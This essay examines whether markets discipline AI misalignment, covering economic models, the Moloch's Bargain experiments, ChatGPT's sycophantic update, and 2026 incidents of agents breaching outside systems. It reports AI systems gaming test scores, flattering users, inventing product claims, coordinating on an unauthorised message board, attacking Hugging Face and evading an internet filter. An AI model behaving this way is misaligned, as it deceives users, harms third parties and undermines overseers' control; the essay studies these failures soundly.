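Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of misaligned models can match a user's values better than any one of them. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios under an instruction to use everyday common sense, and treated these scores as the user's values. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rephrased versions of the instruction, which stood in for imperfect attempts at alignment. The best weighted combination of these 100 sets of scores had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single set.

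In a similar test on films, real viewers' average ratings stood in for the user's values, and the error fell by 71% to 75%, depending on how the researchers restricted the weights. A simple average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single version. The researchers also compared nine language models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and again a weighted combination matched each person more closely than any single model.

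These tests give the condition only modest support. The theorems depend on the largest error in any situation, but the tests measured average squared error, so a mixture could score well and still have a large error in a particular case. Rewording one model's instructions is also a poor substitute for the commercial interests of separate companies.

The researchers then computed equilibria for small simulated markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's outcome. If this held in real markets, a firm could get much of the benefit of competition from just two providers with different interests.

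### Many users, one public model

Users want different things, and a provider may want different things from each user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) compares providers that can offer each user a different model, such as a chatbot that remembers its users, with providers that must offer everyone the same one, such as a model that anyone can download. The paper calls the second case anonymous.

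A simplified version of one of their proofs shows why this matters. Two rival hardware chains want to know which of 20 factories makes the best drill. A chain gets 1 for ordering from the right factory, 0 for ordering from a wrong one, and 0.1 for not ordering. A random guess is worth 0.05 on average, so a chain with no information doesn't order.

Two AI providers know which factory is right, and each favours a different chain. A provider gets 1/3 if its favourite orders from the right factory and 2/3 if the other chain doesn't order. When each provider offers one public model, neither reveals the factory, and both get 2/3. If either revealed it, both chains would order and that provider's payoff would fall to 1/3. The chains therefore get 0.1 each instead of the 1 they could have had.

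If the providers can treat the chains differently, each tells its favourite, and both chains get 1. The providers are worse off, with 1/3 each, but neither can gain by going silent again.

Collina and colleagues prove that when providers personalise their models, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned model that knows what all the providers know. This requires each provider to care about each user's actions separately, and some weighted sum of the providers' aims for each user to come close to that user's aims. A similar guarantee holds for anonymous models under a stricter condition, that each provider's aims are roughly a weighted sum of the users' aims. In survey data, with demographic groups as the users, errors were about 40% larger for the stricter condition than for the first.

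Personalised models may help less if users choose the model they like over the one that serves their interests. Experiments on training models for audiences explore this possibility.

### When prices do the disciplining

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes market pressure that doesn't involve customers leaving or agents losing their jobs. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses some of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to a task of its own. For example, a programming agent might use computing time to find ways of passing tests without writing the software its owner wanted.

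The agent values both the firm's profit and its test scores. It diverts capacity up to the point where

m(X)Π_a = ψ / (b₀ + b).

- b is the amount of capacity that this agent diverts, and X is the total that all agents divert.
- Π_a is the extra profit the firm would make from one more unit of useful computing.
- m(X) is the share of profit that owners can expect to keep, after allowing for the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. The more agents divert, the higher that risk and the lower m.
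- ψ is the weight that the agent puts on its test scores.
- b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion becomes less rewarding.

The left side is the profit the agent gives up by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the resulting gain in test scores. Suppose ψ and b₀ are both 1 and Π_a is 0.5. If nobody expects a loss, m is 1 and the agent diverts 1 unit, since 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If there is instead a 25% chance of a loss that destroys 80% of income, m falls to 0.8, the left side falls to 0.4, and the agent diverts 1.5 units.

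This calculation holds Π_a fixed, but Π_a changes in the full model. When agents divert more, workers have less useful computing to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. If Π_a rose to 0.55 in the example, the agent would divert about 1.27 units instead of 1.5. Pinter calls this price discipline, and workers pay for part of it through lower wages.

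Price discipline works only on an agent that places at least some value on its firm's profit. The risk of a common loss weakens this discipline because the loss would cut the firm's income but not the agent's test scores. If the loss cut both in the same proportion, the risk would not encourage further diversion.

The model also shows that a misaligned goal does not always lead to misconduct. The agent diverts nothing if the first unit of diversion is worth less to it than the profit it would give up.

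### How expectations can sustain misconduct

When agents expect others to divert a lot, they expect a loss, which makes profit worth less to them and diversion more attractive. Pinter gives an example in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect. The 3% and 87% outcomes tend to persist after a small disturbance, but the 35% outcome doesn't. The example assumes a loss would destroy 99% of income, and at 87% diversion the loss is almost certain.

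In this example, agents divert little at first as the weight on test scores rises from zero. Above a weight of about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome remains, and it disappears only if the weight then falls below about 0.017. Fixing the problem would therefore take better-aligned agents than preventing it would have.

### Too much computing capacity, or too little

Owners in Pinter's model buy computing capacity until the last unit costs as much as it earns them. Each owner ignores the effects of every firm doing the same. Wages rise, which weakens price discipline. Some of the new capacity also goes to diversion, which raises the risk of a common loss and encourages agents to divert more. In one numerical example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, while people would be best off with about 0.86.

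The opposite can happen in an economy with two industries. In Pinter's example, consumers buy devices together with software, and the agents that make software divert 61% of their capacity while the agents that make devices divert almost none. If device makers install more capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws the agents that make it back to useful work. Each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units, while each extra unit of software capacity increases it by about 0.63. People would benefit from more device capacity than owners choose to install.

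A small tax on software capacity would therefore make people better off, while one on device capacity would make them worse off. When Pinter varied the weights on test scores in 27 combinations, expanding the device industry slightly still helped in 25 of them. But the result disappears if consumers can easily replace software with devices. A government would need to know a good deal about each industry to tell which one to tax.

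Owners can also spend money on checking their agents' work, for example with tests that the agents can't see in advance. If there is no common risk, they spend slightly too much on this, because when every firm checks more, agents do more useful work, wages rise, and each owner gains less than she expected. With common risk, extra checking also makes losses less likely, so owners could spend too much or too little. It is clearer that moving a little money from computing capacity to checking makes people better off.

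### One controller for many firms

The agents considered so far are each too small to affect wages or the overall risk. Pinter also considers a single AI provider that directs the agents of many firms. This provider takes into account that diversion lowers the wages all its clients pay, which is a reason to divert more, but also puts all their income at risk, which is a reason to divert less.

Which effect is larger depends on the parameter values. Suppose 1% more labour raises output by 0.4%, 1% more useful computing raises it by 0.2%, and agents divert very little. Pinter's formula then implies that the risk effect is larger only if diverting another 1% of capacity would cut expected income by more than about 0.13%. If the cut is smaller, putting more firms under one provider increases diversion.

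### Parameters from language models

Nobody has measured how strongly agents value their test scores, so Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to estimate the parameters for 10,000 imaginary software firms. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1 to 7% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3%, and that only one outcome is possible.

These figures are weak evidence about real agents. The models estimated how much agents would divert without common risk, so the low diversion is mostly an input to the calculation. The calculation adds that common risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The models were also judging systems like themselves, with no data on how agents divide their capacity. Some of their more pessimistic scenarios imply a 68% or 83% chance of a common loss, and Pinter found a combination of values within one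 model's stated ranges that allows three outcomes.

If the central estimates were right, diverting another 1% of capacity would cut expected income by only about 0.01 to 0.04%. The wage effect would then outweigh the risk effect, and a provider that controlled many firms' agents would divert more capacity than separate agents.

### When competition changes the agents themselves

In Pinter's model, the agents' goals never change. Pinter contrasts this with two papers in which selection affects which goals become common. Ely and Szentes (2025) treat AI as software that copies itself and is subject to natural selection, and Chassang (2026) asks whether alignment with human welfare survives in a population of interacting agents. In such a population, a goal can become common because agents that have it spread faster, even if no agent responds to incentives.

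In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), serving people reduces an AI system's ability to spread, so aligned systems die out unless people reward them for it. Full alignment wins if rB ≥ c, where c is the size of that reduction, B is the benefit that people can give in return, and r measures how well they direct it to aligned systems. If aligned and misaligned systems get the same rewards, r is zero and alignment never wins, however large the rewards are.

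With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 25, r must be at least 0.4. Customers can't direct their rewards if they can't tell which systems are aligned.

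## How does training a model to win users change its behaviour?

Customers can change an AI system's behaviour without leaving its provider, because developers train models on people's ratings and choices. This training rewards whatever people approve of, including answers that look good but aren't.

Suppose the hardware chain uses a language model to write two descriptions of each product, lets customers choose between them, and trains the model on the winners. Two in every hundred descriptions contain an invented detail, such as a longer guarantee, and customers choose those over accurate ones 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winners then contain an invented detail. If the model learns to copy the winners exactly, the rate reaches about 11% after ten rounds, even though nobody at the chain asked for false claims and no customer knowingly chose one.

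### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this happens. The title is their name for competitive success that comes at the cost of alignment. They trained two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks:

- In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description.
- In the election task, it wrote a short campaign speech from the biography of a candidate for Congress.
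- In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article.

The instructions told the model to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a text, wrote some thoughts and picked one version.

El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience picked, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two versions.

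They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. A trained model that was only as persuasive as the original would win 50% of the choices. The best results in the paper's abstract are 56.3% for sales, 54.9% for elections and 57.5% for social media. The abstract describes the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales, although the test involved no actual purchases.

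To measure misconduct, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each text. For sales, the question was whether the pitch was an unfair or deceptive trade practice. For disinformation, it was whether the text contained numbers that were not in the source, and for populism, whether it used slogans such as "the system is broken". GPT-4o's answers mostly matched a hand check of 100 texts, but matched less often on whether a post encouraged unsafe behaviour.

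One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini playing the audience, based on a list of traits such as age, education and income. The table shows how much each kind of misconduct changed, averaged over both models and both training methods.

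| | Audience of characters | Audience defined by traits |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in speeches | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in speeches | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | +22.1% | −5.7% |

### How far to trust the results

The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%. After text feedback, sales rose by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's misconduct.

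Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. The 14% increase was from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o judged the texts three times, and its count for the untrained model alone varied from 18 to 26. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation was much clearer, from about 17 posts to 49 after text feedback. But Llama's disinformation fell by 29% after the same training, even though its posts also became more popular.

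Populism rose most consistently. El and Zou count it as misalignment because the model uses it to win approval rather than to inform, though many people wouldn't call it misconduct.

The most obvious weakness is the simulated audience. El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and the trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the simulation seems to have predicted real preferences for sales pitches fairly well. But the participants saw only the two pitches and had no way to check them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things about the world and may punish made-up claims, which would reduce the effect.

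The study also compared trained models only with untrained ones, so it can't separate the effect of pleasing an audience from the effect of further training of any kind. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that training models on ordinary Reddit posts made them less truthful, about as much as training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This is only a rough comparison, because El and Zou's models learned from their own writing. Training a copy on the losing pitches would be a good way to separate the two effects.

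No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), in which AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed each other. It classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims that the recipient could have checked. Agents were more likely to send such emails when their stock was low, and more capable models were no more or less likely to send them. The agents weren't trained to win, so this kind of dishonesty can occur without competitive training. All the agents had rivals, so the results don't show how often they would lie without competition.

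Providers can refuse this kind of training. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on the election task, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Something similar happened to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, when OpenAI began releasing an update to its underlying model, GPT-4o, on 24 April 2025. Users noticed that the updated model constantly agreed with them, even in potentially harmful situations, according to the news report *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. Altman called it "too sycophant-y and annoying". Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

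OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers so that training can make the better ones more likely. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

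Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but it had tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company released the model based on that trial and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI had withdrawn the update within about five days of starting to release it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who spoke up. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to hold back models that fail, even if users like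 them.

User approval therefore helped cause the fault that user complaints later helped fix. The approval came from quick reactions to single answers and from a small trial, while the complaints came from people who had used the model for days and could compare their experiences in public. Their complaints were what Hirschman calls voice, and OpenAI responded before many users could have left.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found mixed reactions to ChatGPT's flattery in online discussions. Some people said they could no longer trust its judgment, and some lost confidence in their own work when they realised the praise had been empty. Others said ChatGPT's support had helped their mental health. OpenAI's two statements don't give the share of users who disliked the update.

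### Do people prefer a model that flatters them?

Milder flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had agreed that all of these people were in the wrong, but the models endorsed their conduct in 51% of cases on average. In one case described by the technology news site The Decoder, a person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

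Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

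But these experiments compared flattery only with disapproval, and people may simply dislike being told off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model as well. In one study, 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

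Two other studies suggest that this preference has limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made economic decisions, some with advice from an ordinary model and some with advice from a version told to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Even the ordinary model gave more arguments for what people were already inclined to do than against it, yet on average its advice moved their choices away from those inclinations. Its answers apparently contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

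*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. One was told to put accuracy first, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth was left unchanged. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the unchanged one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

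Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the ordinary version. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accurate version expressed it.

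These results are fairly consistent. People seem to rate a model lower if it agrees with them less than ordinary models do, but they don't rate it higher for agreeing more. Ibrahim and colleagues' result fits this pattern because they used a second model to strip affirming language from the neutral one, which made it less warm than an ordinary chatbot. Competition therefore probably doesn't keep increasing flattery, but a provider that cuts flattery when its competitors don't may lose users, much as Shleifer's carpet maker loses trade by refusing to employ children.

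How much training rewards flattery also depends on whose opinions the developer collects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied three public collections of human choices between AI answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. The gap grew to 23 percentage points when the user had made an unjustified moral claim. In Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims. A developer could therefore reduce flattery by choosing its raters more carefully, but it would give up some public approval.

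### Faults that look like good service

ChatGPT's users noticed the fault in the April update because it was visible in the chatbot's replies. Anyone can tell when a chatbot gives gushing praise to a bad idea, places the wrong order or writes a program that doesn't run. Customers who rate a model or stop using it are likely to discourage faults like these.

A model that gives way under pressure is much harder to catch. When the ordinary version in Naveed and Fain's test dropped a correct answer, it would have looked to a real user as if she had corrected a mistake, and she would probably have been pleased. Omissions are also hard to spot. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and someone who has just quarrelled with her sister is unlikely to notice that it is missing. Such advice is a credence good, because she can't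 easily find out how the quarrel would have gone if she had apologised.

Some harm appears only slowly and outside people's conversations with the model. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal matters with an AI model for three weeks. Those who used a flattering model found the conversations more helpful than those who used a neutral one, but they became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale) and had little reason to connect this with the model.

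In El and Zou's sales task, the seller chooses the model, but the buyer is deceived. A buyer who gets a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can at least return it. But if a hardware chain's model invents a longer fire rating for a door, the chain sees higher sales and the buyer sees a reassuring description.

Personalisation may make faults harder to spot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before her question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. Hundreds of millions of people encountered the same fault at once after the update to GPT-4o, so they could recognise it in each other's complaints. If a model tailored its flattery to each user, their complaints would have less in common.

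## Have customers punished AI providers whose models misbehaved?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o because users complained. Customers can punish a provider that ignores complaints only if they can leave easily and would leave over misconduct.

### How easily customers switch

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Switching models there takes little work, so its customers should be among the quickest to leave a provider.

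When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, developers moved to it from the previous Claude model, while use of rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also became popular that month without visibly taking users from comparable models. Claude kept its customers even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much and scored higher on a programming test. Fradkin suggests that developers may notice quality differences that tests miss, trust the brand, or use programming tools that work best with Claude.

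These figures are daily totals for each model, so if a thousand developers left Claude for Gemini on the same day that a thousand moved the other way, the totals would not reveal the switching.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer run of OpenRouter data, along with records of individual firms that use models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The most popular model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Customers evidently switch when a better model comes out, although new Claude models again drew their users mainly from older Claude models.

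On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model, which suggests they were trying the others out. Azure sold few popular models other than OpenAI's at the time, so a firm's second model may well have come from the same company. Most firms on Azure were therefore not giving even a tenth of their use there to a rival provider, as they might to keep an alternative ready.

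*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 11% of corporate teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of what large companies spend on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Shares can shift this much with little switching because companies tend to add a provider without dropping the old one, so a falling share is a poor measure of punishment. If a company spends $100,000 a year with OpenAI and adds $100,000 with Anthropic, OpenAI's share of its spending halves, but OpenAI's revenue from that company stays the same.

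Switching may have become easier since. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reported in autumn 2026 that companies were finding it easier to change models and had more bargaining power in contract negotiations. Ramp sells payment cards and spending software to American businesses, so it can see which AI companies they pay. Customers also have more choice. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, although a few large firms still dominate. *Up the Stack* warns that switching may not stay easy, because the leading AI companies are designing their products to be hard to leave.

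### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The largest known protest by AI customers was about a company's actions, not its model's behavior. Activists started a campaign called QuitGPT in January 2026, and it grew rapidly at the end of February. On 27 February, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to the ones Anthropic wanted, but many users saw the deal as a betrayal.

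Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On the Saturday, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store, up from 124th a month earlier, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

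The percentages make the protest look bigger than it was. Lee does not say how many people deleted the app, and if few do so on a normal day, four times as many is still a small number. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but some people probably use it less at weekends. Compared with the week before, the fall was 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

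*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) compares the 2.5 million signatures the campaign claimed with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. The signatures equal less than 0.3% of those users. Alberto estimates that even if 10 million people had left, OpenAI would have lost about $10 million a month in subscriptions. The company was aiming for revenue of about $2.5 billion a month.

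ChatGPT was losing market share long before the Pentagon deal. Its share of American mobile users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok grew. Hale's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's share had dropped below 50% for the first time, evidently on a different measure, and that Gemini was gaining. But ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users by then. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), OpenAI was claiming 1.2 billion weekly users by late November, a third more than at the time of the boycott.

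The protest mattered more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Customers who can't hurt a very large provider can still make a small rival much bigger, which gives the rival a reason to behave in ways those customers notice and like.

### When agents broke into other people's systems

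In the summer of 2026 the two leading providers disclosed that their agents had entered outsiders' computer systems without permission. This is closer to the misconduct that market discipline would have to prevent.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and reported on 26 August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were trying more to find out how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

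Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and that an agent in training had got around a filter on its internet access to question an outside chatbot.

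The table's last column gives the most direct evidence of customers' reactions, which comes from Ramp. AI companies measure and charge for use by the token, a small piece of text.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | How it came out | Ramp's customers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Share of firms paying OpenAI up 1.12 points in September, to 40.6% |
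| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic announced the breaches on 30 July | Share of firms paying Anthropic up 0.25 points in September, to 43.8%; spending on its tokens down 13% that month |
| OpenAI agents probe American government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September | Share of firms paying OpenAI unchanged in October; spending on its tokens up 2.1% |
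| OpenAI agent in training questions an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September | Same as above |

The Hugging Face attack became public within days because the victim noticed it. At least one of Anthropic's breaches happened in April, so more than three months may have passed before customers could respond to it.

### Did the customers leave?

The 13% fall in spending on Anthropic's tokens does not look like punishment for misbehaviour, because OpenAI was gaining business customers even though its agents had carried out the best-known attack. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported the recovery on 24 August, five weeks after OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents. Ramp's customers spent almost the same in total on tokens in September as in August, so much of the money that Anthropic lost probably went to OpenAI.

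Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, explains the company's weak summer differently. He writes that customers disliked several recent Claude models, that some had concerns about data retention with another model, Claude Fable, and that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was impressive. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip, but not the breaches.

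Spending on tokens by Ramp's customers jumped 42% in July and then grew only 1.5% over the next two months. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October while the average price of a token fell 21%. If both figures cover the same month and the same purchases, businesses used about 29% more tokens than in September. That increase is hard to reconcile with widespread fear of AI agents, although it doesn't show which provider's agents they were using.

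Anthropic's revenue followed a similar pattern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, and Zvi gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% on the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore kept growing in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed the breaches, but growth slowed from nearly 150% to 45%. A later report, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), puts the third quarter at $16.96 billion. All these figures are probably unaudited, because companies normally publish results for part of a year without a full audit.

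OpenAI said that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled. These figures are also unaudited, and OpenAI was trying to raise money when it gave them.

According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total. This figure doesn't show whether some customers left. It would also be 900% if a tenth of them had left and the rest had increased their spending tenfold.

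A few customers could hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue from firms, and Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A threat from one of those five would matter more to Anthropic than thousands of cancelled subscriptions. Such a threat might be private, like the talks between large shareholders and managers, and not show up in public data unless the customer carried it out.

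### Why customers might not mind

The agents broke into other people's systems during the providers' own tests and training, not while working for customers, so a customer whose purchasing agent had placed every order correctly had no complaint of its own. The victims were Hugging Face and the three organisations that Claude breached, and cancelling a subscription would have done little to protect them.

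A customer that did object had no obvious alternative provider. If the chain had dropped OpenAI on 21 July and moved its purchasing to Anthropic, it would have learned nine days later that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, the first of them months earlier. This is another case of correlated failure, and it matters more for market discipline than shared mistakes on exam questions do.

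The share of Ramp's firms paying SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%. Kharazian credits its programming tools, a popular agent and its large supply of computing power. Nothing in his data favors the alternative explanation that customers were looking for a provider that hadn't been in the news for break-ins, though the timing would fit.

### What the figures could be hiding

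The incidents may still have hurt the providers' business. We don't know how many customers OpenAI would have had in October if its agents had never attacked Hugging Face. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and probably attracted customers whom the incident would otherwise have driven away.

Ramp's data wouldn't reveal a small effect anyway. The share of Ramp's firms paying OpenAI rose by more than a percentage point in September and didn't change in October, with no obvious reason for the difference. If the Hugging Face attack had driven away about one in eighty of OpenAI's customers on Ramp, the share would have fallen by only half a point, too little to distinguish from such changes. Ramp's customers also include many technology companies and start-ups, which may be unusually tolerant of AI accidents. And a company that keeps paying OpenAI for chatbots but cancels a plan to give agents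 access to its accounts still counts as a customer.

Anthropic doesn't work as a comparison for OpenAI, because both had incidents within the same few weeks. A better test would compare firms that let a provider's agents work inside their systems with firms that only use the same provider's chatbot to draft letters. New models and lower prices would affect both groups to some extent, but news of a break-in should worry the first group much more. If that group cut its spending in the weeks after 20 July and the other didn't, that would be decent evidence that customers punished the provider.

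Ramp began publishing spending by department in November, which allows a crude version of this test. Engineering teams, the main users of programming agents, accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could classify in October, and their spending had fallen from its summer peak. Spending by customer-support teams rose from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3%. Fear of agents could produce this pattern, but so could cheaper programming models and a fashion for customer-service chatbots, which are often agents themselves. Kharazian doesn't present the shift as a reaction to the incidents.

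The protest against the Pentagon deal had a clearer effect because it was sudden. Millions of people heard about it on the same day, and daily app data show the jump. The Hugging Face story came out over six weeks in technical reports, and few readers could have said what the agents had done wrong.

### What made the companies pause

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the months after the incidents. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety rules, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped its external hacking tests and paused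 the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI went further and paused training, testing and all tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the agent that had questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to the agents that had probed government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

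The companies' own tests and accidents explain most of these decisions. Hugging Face also played a part by detecting the attack, but as a victim rather than as a customer taking its business elsewhere. Customers are very unlikely to have forced OpenAI's September pause by leaving, since more of Ramp's firms paid OpenAI that month than the month before.

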